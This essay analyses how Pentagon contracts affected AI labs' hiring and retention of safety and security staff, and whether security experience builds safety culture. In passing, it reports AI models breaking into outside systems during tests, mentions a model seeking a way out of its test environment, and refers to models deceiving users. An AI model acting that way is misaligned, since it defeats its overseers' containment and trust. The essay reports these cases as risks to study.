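Suppose a hypothetical lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are safety researchers. Over a year, 20% of the safety researchers leave, compared with 5% of the other employees. The lab now has 80 safety researchers and 855 other employees, so safety researchers' share of the staff has fallen from 10% to about 8.6%.

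This change is small in one year but can build up. If the same departure rates held for three years in a row and the lab hired nobody, safety researchers' share of the staff would fall to about 6.2%. Hiring can restore the original share only if the lab deliberately hires a higher proportion of safety researchers than it had before. To get back to 1,000 employees after the first year, it would need 65 new people. If it hired at the original ratio of one safety researcher for every nine others, safety researchers would still be only about 8.7% of the staff. To return to 10%, it would need to fill 20 of the 65 positions, or nearly a third, with safety researchers.

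The formula also applies to groups within the safety staff. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 safety researchers regularly argue against risky decisions, and half of them resign over a military contract while everyone else stays. The lab loses 15% of its safety researchers, but the share who regularly object falls from 30% to about 18%. Critics of defense work worry mainly about this kind of change, which an outsider who knew only the size of the safety team would badly underestimate.

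Far fewer people are publicly known to have left than in these examples. If DeepMind had 100 safety researchers among 4,000 employees, counting both Turner and Kirsch, the three public resignations would have reduced safety researchers' share of staff from 2.5% to about 2.45%. Another 18 safety researchers would have had to leave to match the 20% rate in the first example. Ordinary turnover might account for about ten of those in a year, so the contract would have had to drive out the other eight or so without any of them saying so publicly.

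## Does refusing military terms help a lab attract safety researchers?

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, 2026. OpenAI, which claimed much the same red lines, accepted a version of the terms the next day, hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic. If refusing attracts safety researchers, Anthropic should have recruited more of them from OpenAI that spring than it had before.

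The evidence that refusing military terms helps a lab attract safety researchers is weak. Job candidates strongly preferred Anthropic in 2026, but in 2025 engineers were already much more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. Nobody who moved between the two labs appears to have publicly named the Pentagon deal as a reason.

### The reaction inside OpenAI

Goldman reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about an emerging agreement with the government at a company-wide meeting on Friday afternoon, only a few hours before he announced it. He said the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack," meaning the technical and human controls around a model, and would not force the company to override a model's refusal. Earlier that week, he had publicly backed Anthropic's red lines while negotiating OpenAI's deal.

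*Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that by the next day, 93 OpenAI employees and 573 Google employees had signed an open letter asking their leaders to turn down the Pentagon's requests. The passage quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Stands Firm Against Demands for Its Technology by the Pentagon* describes the Pentagon as still negotiating with both companies, so the organizers must have written the letter before OpenAI signed its deal. Some of the 93 were therefore trying to prevent a deal whose terms they had not yet seen. Even if all 93 worked on safety, they would be less than half of OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff.

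Fewer people signed the legal brief supporting Anthropic in March. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, counted more than 30 signers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Eighteen came from DeepMind, so at least a dozen came from OpenAI.

Three people who work on safety at OpenAI publicly took different positions on its Pentagon deal. Leo Gao, who works on keeping models aligned with human intentions and values, accused the company of accepting "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Jasmine Wang wanted independent lawyers to analyze the contract and reposted both favorable and hostile readings of it (Gold, *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*). Boaz Barak defended the deal and, according to The Information, was among those who tried to calm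 colleagues.

Barak and Gao disagreed partly about what would restrain the Pentagon. Barak thought Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff," because any supplier depends on how the Pentagon interprets the wording. OpenAI relies more on technical controls, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It keeps its models in the cloud, runs software that screens requests, and promises to keep safety and alignment researchers with security clearances "in the loop." A safety researcher who agrees with Barak could see the deal as a reason to stay, since somebody has to build and run those controls. One who agrees with Gao would see colleagues lending credibility to a contract that conceded the most important issue.

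On March 2, Altman wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" its deal with the Pentagon, which "just looked opportunistic and sloppy." OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers, such as phone location records. Intelligence agencies like the NSA would need a separate agreement. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said the change significantly improved the surveillance terms but did not address autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

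Staff had less influence over how the Pentagon would use the models. At another company-wide meeting on Tuesday, Altman told employees that they might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but that they "don't get to weigh in on that," according to a source cited in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

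One employee told Gold that many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon. Others were annoyed that outsiders were calling Anthropic heroic after it had worked for years with the Pentagon and Palantir. Many also accepted that OpenAI should support the government and were mainly upset that the company had rushed such an important contract.

Letting employees criticize the deal publicly may have helped OpenAI keep some of these people. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted that he didn't think the deal "was worth it," and later that he was "incredibly proud to work somewhere where people can speak their mind." Someone who can criticize the company publicly and then sees it change the contract within three days has less reason to quit than someone whose employer ignores a petition.

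### Who changed labs

Max Schwarzer's move from OpenAI to Anthropic fits the theory best. Schwarzer, a vice president of research at OpenAI, announced it within a week of the deal. In a statement quoted in exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026), he said he wanted to return to hands-on research in reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding good results) and to support his friends at Anthropic "at this important time."

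That last phrase may refer to the dispute with the Pentagon. But Schwarzer also wrote that many of the people he most trusted had joined Anthropic over the previous couple of years, which would have been a good reason to move regardless of the dispute. Senior researchers don't usually arrange a new job in a few days, so he had probably been considering the move before OpenAI signed. He was also going to Anthropic to work on reinforcement learning, which labs use mainly to make models more capable, so his move is weak evidence about safety researchers.

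Caitlin Kalinowski was the only person to publicly blame the military deal for resigning from OpenAI, and the company stressed that she was not a researcher, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026).

Anthropic's other famous recruits of 2026 are even weaker evidence. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined in May to work on pre-training, the stage of training that gives Claude most of its knowledge (Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026)). John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AI research, left Google for Anthropic in July, three months after Google signed its own Pentagon contract. Neither is known for safety research, and neither appears to have mentioned military work, although the timing is consistent with military terms having influenced them.

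OpenAI kept attracting prominent people too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer from Google in the same month. Lilian Weng, a cofounder of the startup Thinking Machines, was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve later ones. Weng had led safety work at OpenAI before she left in 2024, so the Pentagon deal evidently did not deter everyone with a background in safety.

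As far as the public record shows, none of the five people who resigned from OpenAI or Google over military work has taken a job at Anthropic. Some may still join, since two of them left only in October. But people who feel strongly enough to resign may not want to work at another military supplier, even one with better terms.

Safety researchers were also moving from OpenAI to Anthropic before either lab had a classified contract. Jan Leike joined Anthropic in 2024, and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, followed him to focus more on AI safety, according to The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic*. A safety researcher who made the same move in March 2026 could have been following their example rather than reacting to the labs' dealings with the Pentagon.

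### Applications and accepted offers

Figures on job seekers are broader but mostly describe engineers. Gergely Orosz's *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for 51% of coaching requests at interviewing.io, a company that coaches people for job interviews. OpenAI's share was 16%, which leaves about 35% for Anthropic. Orosz suggests a "halo effect" from Anthropic's "seemingly principled stance" as one of several possible causes of its larger share.

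Interviewing.io began coaching people for frontier labs only in 2026, so nobody can compare these shares with earlier ones. Anthropic might have had the same lead in 2025.

A second set of interview data suggests that the refusal was not the main attraction, because interest was growing in AI companies with and without military contracts. Washington State University's *The State of the Tech Job Market in 2026* (2026) covers more than 231,000 practice sessions between January and June. Candidates increasingly prepared for interviews at Anthropic, OpenAI and Anduril, which makes weapons.

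Anthropic has a large lead in the share of offers that candidates accept, which is a more direct measure of recruiting success. Interview Query's *Your Odds of Getting the Offer Have Never Been Lower* analyzes interview reports that candidates posted online. Candidates accepted 86.5% of the offers they reported from Anthropic, and 95% of those for engineering and research jobs. They accepted barely 45% of the offers they reported from OpenAI and roughly half of those from Google.

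These rates are too low, because people who accept a job seldom post about the interview. The size of the error is unknown, but if candidates who decline an offer were three times as likely to post as those who accept, OpenAI's true acceptance rate would be about 71% and Anthropic's about 95%. The gap would shrink from 41 percentage points to 24, which is still large.

I trust these figures as evidence that candidates prefer Anthropic, but they can't show why. Interview Query does not separate offers from before February 2026 from later ones, and it groups safety researchers with other technical workers.

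A better test would compare the change in each lab's acceptance rate among safety researchers, but this would probably still exaggerate the effect because the labs compete for the same people. Suppose 100 candidates hold offers from both labs, and before the dispute 60 choose Anthropic and 40 choose OpenAI. If the dispute leads ten of them to choose Anthropic instead of OpenAI, the split becomes 70 to 30, and the gap doubles from 20 points to 40 even though only a tenth of the candidates chose differently.

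### Retention before and after the split

Anthropic was already keeping a larger share of its recruits than DeepMind or OpenAI before it refused the Pentagon's terms. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. The figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. SignalFire thought some of this was natural for a fashionable young company, but called the scale of the shift striking.

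DeepMind kept 78% of its recruits, nearly as large a share as Anthropic did, although Google Cloud was already selling its technology to militaries by 2024. This counts against military policy as an explanation for retention.

There is no good retention figure for the period after the split. Orosz wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic still had the highest retention of the AI labs, but a two-year rate published that month can only include people hired by mid-2024, and most of those two years came before the dispute. A two-year rate for people who joined after the split will not be available until 2028. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026), also from June, gives no retention figures for individual labs.

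Monthly departure counts would show an effect much sooner. If safety researchers had left OpenAI at a steady rate until February and then at twice that rate until the summer, while Anthropic's rate stayed the same, there would be good reason to suspect the Pentagon deal. The labs have these numbers but have not published them.

### What else changed

Even good data on departures would be hard to interpret, because Anthropic became a much more lucrative place to work in 2026. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* puts the company's value at $965 billion after its latest funding round and mentions reports that it was aiming for $2 trillion in its IPO. Shares worth $1 million at the first valuation would be worth about $2 million at the second, if the company issued no new shares. Many people would accept a job with that potential gain whatever they thought of the Pentagon.

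Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried that employees' wealth could make it harder to keep those committed to the company's mission. Committed staff can afford to leave once they sell their shares, and the prospect of wealth gives people who care mostly about money more reason to apply. So Anthropic might have a high retention rate even as the proportion of safety-minded staff falls.

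Researchers also like to work on the best models, and Anthropic was doing well. Orosz thought it had more momentum than OpenAI. In June the US government considered Anthropic's Fable 5 model powerful enough to put export controls on it. Semafor, which reported the controls, also wrote that Anthropic's fights with the White House had mostly strengthened its reputation with the engineers it was trying to recruit. This is plausible, though it is a journalist's judgment.

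Some of Anthropic's success may have resulted from the refusal. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time just after the dispute, apparently because people were switching from ChatGPT in protest. If a researcher then joined Anthropic because it was famous and growing quickly, the refusal would have helped recruit them even if they didn't care about military contracts.

The Pentagon deal was only one of many possible reasons for a safety researcher to leave OpenAI in 2026. Three weeks before the deal, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) reported that senior people were leaving because the company had moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. One of them was Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research on mental health. At about the same time, OpenAI broke up its seven-person mission alignment team (Platformer,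 *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). Later in the year, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left after a reorganization (The Next Web).

### How safety researchers see Anthropic

Just as a broken weapons pledge could put off safety researchers who have no objection to military work, Anthropic's refusal of military terms could attract them, because a promise kept under threat is more credible than an untested one. The contract was worth only about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue (Fortune, 2026), but by refusing the terms, the company risked a designation that could have cost it far more.

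Refusing may also have kept Anthropic from losing people. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) noted before the deadline that Amodei could lose the trust of top staff if he gave in, because they had joined over the company's promises about responsible AI. Departures from OpenAI can't show how many safety researchers Anthropic would have lost by signing, because OpenAI's staff had joined with different expectations. Anthropic might have lost many more than OpenAI did.

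But in the same month, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models. These commitments probably mattered more to many safety researchers than the limits on military use, because they dealt directly with the risk of losing control of AI. Anyone judging whether Anthropic keeps its word got mixed evidence within a few days.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety, according to PBS (2026). He made the same criticism of both, even though they had made opposite decisions about the Pentagon.

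In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company," mainly because the company warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Because the group was so mixed, the total is a poor measure of what safety researchers think, but it shows that people still disputed whether Anthropic was safe after it refused the Pentagon.

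Anthropic doesn't offer much to people who object to all military work. When it refused the Pentagon's terms, it said it would rather continue the work and its models would remain available on the terms it had proposed. Defense employers also kept looking for people who could use those models. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic Claude users stay the course at Defense Department* counts 88 advertisements mentioning Anthropic or Claude in the first three months of 2026 on ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, compared with 89 in all of 2025. Most of those three months came before the government's ban, so later figures may be lower.

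OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, said that Anthropic's existing classified models ran with some of their usual safeguards reduced or removed. She was defending OpenAI's contract and describing a competitor's models, so her account needs some caution. If she is right, a safety researcher who cares more about technical safeguards than contract terms might have preferred OpenAI's arrangement.

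Anthropic's position on national security has also contributed to at least one researcher's departure. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had worked on Claude for about a year, left for Google DeepMind in 2025. He wrote in a blog post that he strongly disagreed with Anthropic's "anti-China statements," which he said accounted for about 40% of his decision. Yao was not a safety researcher, and he objected to how the company talked about China rather than to weapons or surveillance. Many AI researchers at American labs come from China, so a lab that presents its work as part of a contest with that country could lose some of them even if it limits military use of its models.

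## Does defense work bring security-minded people into AI labs?

Defense work brings people with security clearances into AI labs, but most of the jobs the labs advertise for them are in security, policy, and engineering for government customers. OpenAI has also promised that safety researchers with clearances will help oversee the Pentagon's use of its models, but it has not said how many. The labs would probably have hired many of the security staff even without defense work, because foreign spies want to steal their models.

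### The argument in favor

Several people have made parts of the argument that military contracts attract careful people who then make a lab safer, but no well-known supporter of defense work seems to have made the whole argument.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the labs compared their security with that of "random tech startups" instead of national defense projects. He thought private companies lacked expertise on attacks by foreign states, while places like the National Security Agency had a great deal of it.

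Aschenbrenner also thought better security would make AI safer. A terrorist group that steals a model can get around its safeguards, and an American lab that loses its lead to China has less time to make its next model safe. But he wanted the government to help protect the labs, which it could do without buying anything from them.

OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan was previously chief of staff to the secretary of the Army. According to Kahn, she said that responsible use of AI on classified networks should include "the direct involvement of AI experts in consequential AI use cases." Those experts need clearances to see what the model is doing.

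The strongest version of the argument depends on how security clearances work. An American company can get them for its staff only if a government agency or an existing contractor sponsors the company for specific work that requires access to secrets. A lab with no classified work therefore has few people who can see how the military uses AI or read classified reports about who is trying to break into the lab. Once it signs a classified contract, it can get clearances for some of its safety researchers, and it has to hire people who know how to guard secrets and pass inspections.

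Classified work also helps with recruiting. Someone who leaves the CIA normally has about two years to find another job that uses their clearance before they need a new investigation. A lab with classified contracts can offer them such a job.

### Jobs that require a clearance

Some jobs at OpenAI would not exist without classified work. OpenAI has advertised for a *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* to run security on its most restricted government programs. Applicants need Top Secret eligibility and a current counterintelligence polygraph. The manager sets up secure rooms, prepares for government inspections, and has the authority to stop work that would break the security rules.

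This manager enforces secrecy rules and can stop work, with outside inspectors as backing. People worried about AI safety have asked for an employee with similar powers. The manager could stop an engineer from taking a classified document home, but the job as advertised gives them no say over whether a model is reliable enough for the task the Pentagon has given it.

Another advertisement, OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist*, is for a job managing employees' clearance requests. It describes the work as a "high-volume operational queue," so OpenAI is probably getting clearances for more than a handful of people. It doesn't specify which jobs those people do.

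The labs also want engineers with clearances to work directly with government customers. OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer job requires an active Top Secret clearance and up to 50% travel. Anthropic has advertised a similar job helping national security customers set up Claude. These engineers mainly make the product useful to the customer, and nothing in the advertisements suggests that the labs choose them for caution.

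People hired for defense work could still teach the rest of the lab about security. OpenAI's job listing *Applied AI Engineer, Cyber, Government* asks for at least seven years of experience in cybersecurity or related engineering, including work with government customers or national security teams. The engineer is supposed to turn lessons from deployments into feedback for OpenAI's product, engineering and research teams. Someone who has spent years breaking into networks for the government could probably tell researchers a lot about how attackers would misuse a model, but may not be able to share the most useful examples because most of those researchers don't have clearances.

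OpenAI's promise of safety researchers with security clearances is the most relevant part of its case, but also the least specific. OpenAI expects these researchers to help improve its systems over time, but it doesn't say how much of the Pentagon's use they can see or whether they can stop any of it. They might read logs every day or only answer engineers' questions.

Even if OpenAI keeps the promise in full, it may not gain any safety researchers, because it could get clearances for people it already employs. If ten of its safety staff started spending half their time on the Pentagon's use of its models, that work might be valuable, but OpenAI would have the equivalent of five fewer people for everything else unless it hired replacements.

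Most security recruits also could not move into ordinary safety jobs. OpenAI's job posting *Researcher, Misalignment Research* describes a team that builds demonstrations of how future AI systems could go wrong, and years of running secure facilities would help little with that work.

### Hires from the armed forces and intelligence agencies

OpenAI has hired more than a dozen people from the national security world, according to Jacobin's *OpenAI Is Bleeding Cash. Its Solution?*, a hostile account. Joseph Larson is an OpenAI vice president who heads its government business and once led AI and autonomy efforts for Project Maven, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Joseph Larson Joins Arkenstone Defense’s Board as Lead Independent Director*. Google's staff forced the company out of Maven eight years ago, but experience on the program is now a qualification for a senior job at a frontier lab.

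In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had been secretary of the Army until September, as an adviser on national security. OpenAI said he would help its teams understand what national security institutions need. But Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, that OpenAI hires senior officials to strengthen its relationship and business with the government.

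Lee is probably right about most of the well-known people. In the Army, Driscoll pushed for cheap battlefield drones, commercial software and less bureaucracy for drone contractors. He may turn out to be a careful adviser, but his record is mostly in getting the military to adopt technology faster.

Counterintelligence staff, who look for spies and leakers, fit the favorable claim better. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired nine people for such work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, credits the figures to the jobs-data company Revelio Labs and adds that OpenAI's hires rose from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026.

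Both labs increased this hiring by a factor of about 2.4 in the year that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and Anthropic refused them. If military contracts were the main reason for hiring these people, Anthropic should have fallen behind. The comparison is rough because the numbers are small, both companies were growing quickly, and Anthropic had been a military supplier and wanted to remain one. Still, I think it is the best available evidence on the question, and it suggests that contracts mostly don't cause this kind of hiring.

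Espionage explains AI labs' hiring of security-minded people better than defense work does. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Before it went public, Anthropic warned investors that people were applying for jobs there under false identities.

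In autumn 2026, a recording device was found behind a television in a room where OpenAI executives met, according to 虎嗅网. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who said AI companies needed tighter controls on what employees can see.

The labs still need to improve their security a great deal. In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* described security reviews that put both labs at or just below level three on a five-level scale. Labs at that level need more security staff whoever their customers are.

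Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) links the rush to hire intelligence veterans to the contracts they could help win. It describes work for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies as a lifeline for AI companies whose valuations might fall. Contracts could easily be why labs hire senior officials with good connections in Washington, even if they hire investigators mainly to catch spies.

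The order of events at OpenAI doesn't establish whether defense work brings security-minded people into AI labs. The dates in the table come from Constantin, Rogelberg, 虎嗅网 and Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*.

| Date | Security and military recruits | Defense work |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Advertises for insider-risk investigators | Relaxes its ban on military uses |
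| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the NSA, joins the board | |
| Late 2024 | | Partnership with Anduril |
| June 2025 | Has already hired a former Pentagon official to lead national security policy | $200 million Pentagon contract |
| August 2025 | Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran, becomes head of corporate security | |
| February 2026 | | Agreement to put models on classified networks |
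| November 2026 | Driscoll joins as an adviser | |

OpenAI was looking for people to investigate insiders well before it had a large military contract, which supports the espionage explanation. But a company that hopes to win contracts might hire the necessary staff in advance. Nakasone joined the board a year before the $200 million contract, so his appointment may have helped OpenAI win the contract rather than resulted from it.

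A job that requires a clearance doesn't necessarily depend on a military contract. OpenAI now wants a senior investigator with a US government clearance and eight years of experience to protect the company from insiders and outside attackers, 虎嗅网 reports. In early 2024 it asked for three years of experience. For a job like this, a clearance may be useful mainly because it shows that the government has already checked the applicant's background.

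Anthropic also asks for clearances. In May 2026, after its break with the Pentagon, it was advertising for a *National Security Policy Lead, Cyber*, a cybersecurity policy job requiring a Top Secret clearance that is active or was active within the past two years. The job has some connection to safety, since it includes shaping the company's rules on how to prevent hackers from misusing its models. Anthropic evidently still wanted to hire people with clearances after refusing the Pentagon's terms.

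### What labs learn from government testers

Government experts can teach a lab's existing staff about threats they would otherwise know little about. The best-documented example is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons. Few people outside government know what information would really help someone build a nuclear bomb, and those who do usually can't discuss it.

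Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) worked within legal limits on sharing nuclear information. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of them. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish conversations about weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list so that it could legally share it, and Anthropic's team used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones.

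Anthropic couldn't show the NNSA its users' conversations, so it tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. The overall accuracy of 96.2% implies that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were dangerous. Real conversations are overwhelmingly harmless, so the test was a poor guide to false alarms. On real traffic, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second system, which looks at several flagged conversations together, corrected the mistake.

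This improved safety, and I think it is stronger evidence for the value of government expertise than any of the famous hires. But the partnership didn't require a Pentagon contract. It began in April 2024, more than a year before Anthropic signed one. Some of the people who built the classifier didn't need a clearance either, because the NNSA had prepared a version of the list for them.

Anthropic's project with the Department of Energy was linked to classified work. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the partners were originally looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings. A lab that refused all classified work might have found it harder to start such a partnership. Anthropic's experience shows only that a lab can start one without selling models to the armed forces.

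Testing for cyber risks has created at least one job at OpenAI. The job ad, *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead*, attributes the post to government orders for more national security testing and classified benchmarks. Ideal applicants have a Top Secret clearance and a background in cyber operations or in testing AI systems. This is the closest of the advertised clearance jobs to safety research, because the test results are supposed to inform OpenAI's safeguards and its decisions about dangerous capabilities. But the person hired will mainly manage relations with the government, while OpenAI's safety and security teams will often design and run the tests.

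OpenAI was also looking for a security researcher by September 2025, five months before its classified agreement. The researcher would map weaknesses in an AI system, from its training data to its hardware, and might work with government partners. Applicants didn't need a clearance but had to be eligible for one. A safety researcher could learn a lot from a colleague like this, because someone who steals or tampers with a model can undo the safety work on it.

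For biological risks, labs can work with and learn from civilian testers, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, without taking on defense work.

AI labs can learn about spies and nuclear weapons from the government, but much less about how models misbehave. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) describes the US government's teams of AI experts as typically small and overextended. It also says that most American AI security talent works outside government, with hundreds of researchers working on alignment, safety and security at companies like Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The government is therefore more likely to learn from labs about whether a model is deceiving its users than to teach them.

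### People who want to serve their country

Some people may apply to a lab because it works with the military. Driscoll said he joined OpenAI to help put AI to work "for the people who keep us safe," though he is not a typical applicant, since he is a former Army secretary and his job was specially created. Others in the field probably feel the same way, since more people in the CSET survey liked Pentagon-funded work than disliked it. But no lab has published figures showing that more veterans or former officials applied after it signed a contract.

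Pay may explain more of the movement from government to the labs. According to 虎嗅网, most counterintelligence jobs at AI companies pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, and top security chiefs can earn $1 million to $4 million including shares. Most career federal employees earn less than $200,000, so the higher pay can attract investigators with families and mortgages even if they feel no sense of mission.

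A former Secret Service agent said that OpenAI and Anthropic were struggling to fill the jobs even at these salaries. When so few people are qualified, a lab that attracts one of them with a military contract may be taking that person from another lab or from the government. The lab becomes more secure, but the security of the industry as a whole improves less, and the government loses an expert if the person worked there.

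### Who cannot do the work

Security clearances exclude a large part of the labs' workforce because, with rare exceptions, only US citizens can get them. In its advertisement for a government engineer, OpenAI rules out sponsoring H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use to work in the United States. Anthropic includes its usual statement about sponsoring visas in its advertisement for a cyber policy specialist, but almost nobody who needs a visa could meet the clearance requirement.

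The rule especially affects Google DeepMind's staff in London. British citizens there can get British clearances, but these don't automatically give them access to American classified systems. If Google wanted its own safety researchers to monitor how the Pentagon uses Gemini, it would have to rely mostly on its American staff, however well its London researchers understood the model.

Moral objections further reduce the number of safety staff who can oversee classified use. Suppose a lab has 200 safety staff and 120 of them are US citizens. If a quarter of the citizens refuse to help the military, 90 people are left, and some of those won't want to take a polygraph or will fail the background check. Fewer than half of the safety staff could then oversee classified use, and all of them would have agreed to take part. Colleagues who objected might have noticed misuse sooner, but they could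 not check the overseers' work.

Security experts can also object to defense work, as René Mayrhofer's resignation from Google showed. Strict security can itself drive people away, even without military involvement. Situational Awareness recommends that researchers work in sealed rooms under constant monitoring, with "substantially reduced freedoms to leave." A lab that followed this advice would be much harder to steal from, but many researchers would probably work elsewhere.

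## Does security experience strengthen a lab's safety culture?

The case for defense work depends partly on security staff passing on careful habits to the rest of a lab. Parts of the US military run very dangerous technology with few accidents. But those units built their habits over years of practice on their own equipment, and other parts of the military have hidden serious mistakes. In 2026, AI models broke into outside systems during tests at several labs. Security experience probably helps a lab contain its models, but it didn't ensure that staff acted on early warnings.

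### How people define and measure safety culture

The term "safety culture" spread after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, when an expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency used it. The group at first blamed the accident mainly on the plant's operators, but in 1992 it put more of the blame on the reactor's design. Operators and designers can both make fatal mistakes if their organization discourages people from raising problems. Safety culture means the shared habits that determine whether people raise them.

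Assessors of safety culture usually rely on inspections and staff surveys. The American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. It scores each plant from one to four but doesn't publish the scores.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI labs, uses a five-level scale from safety engineering. At the bottom, "pathological" organizations deny problems and blame people for them. Above them are reactive, bureaucratic and proactive organizations. At the top, "generative" organizations look for hidden weaknesses before these cause an accident. An auditor using this scale has to find out what staff do when they notice something wrong, as well as whether the company has a policy.

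Published scores for AI companies mostly cover their policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' written safety rules on 65 criteria, including some on risk culture. Anthropic scored highest, at only 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. These scores are weak evidence about culture, because a company can write an excellent policy and ignore it. They also go out of date. Anthropic would probably score lower now that it has dropped its pause commitments.

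Some researchers doubt that anyone can deliberately create a culture. In *NASA Cultures*, Todd La Porte, who helped study safety on aircraft carriers, calls organizational culture a "slippery concept." *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating a safety culture as a component that solves a problem by itself. If that's right, a lab can't acquire a safety culture just by hiring people who used to work in one.

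### Security guards against other people

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates the two fields by intent, with security dealing with deliberate attacks and safety with unintended failures. The nuclear industry distinguishes sabotage from accidents in much the same way.

Safety and security overlap somewhat in AI. A model that looks for a way out of its test environment behaves like an intruder, even though nobody is attacking the lab. Security skills may therefore be more useful in AI safety than in, say, reactor design.

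But safety researchers also worry about their own lab's haste. A manager might shorten a test because a competitor is about to release a model. Better security won't help in this case because there is no adversary. It could even increase the risk, because a lab that is confident it can protect a more powerful model might build it sooner, before anyone understands how it behaves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that safety research has to improve safety relative to a model's general capabilities.

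### Aircraft carriers, submarines and reactors

The best evidence for military safety habits comes from the flight decks of US aircraft carriers, where young crews launch and land jets among fuel and live bombs. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) draws on time spent aboard these ships to examine why they had so few serious accidents. Researchers now call organizations like these high-reliability organizations. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argues that people who use AI for high-risk work need to run the same kind of organization around it.

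On a flight deck, even the lowest-ranked sailor has a duty to suspend operations when something looks dangerous, without asking a superior first. Officers may criticize the decision later, but they don't penalize a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. A sailor who feared punishment would wait to be sure, and there isn't time for that on a flight deck.

The crew also checks everything several times. Each landing plane catches a cable, and separate teams set four arresting engines by hand to match the plane's weight. Up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening for a wrong setting. By April 1987, the crew of USS Enterprise had made about a million settings with no recorded error that cost an aircraft. Experienced crew members estimate that the whole fleet had six or seven serious errors in twenty years.

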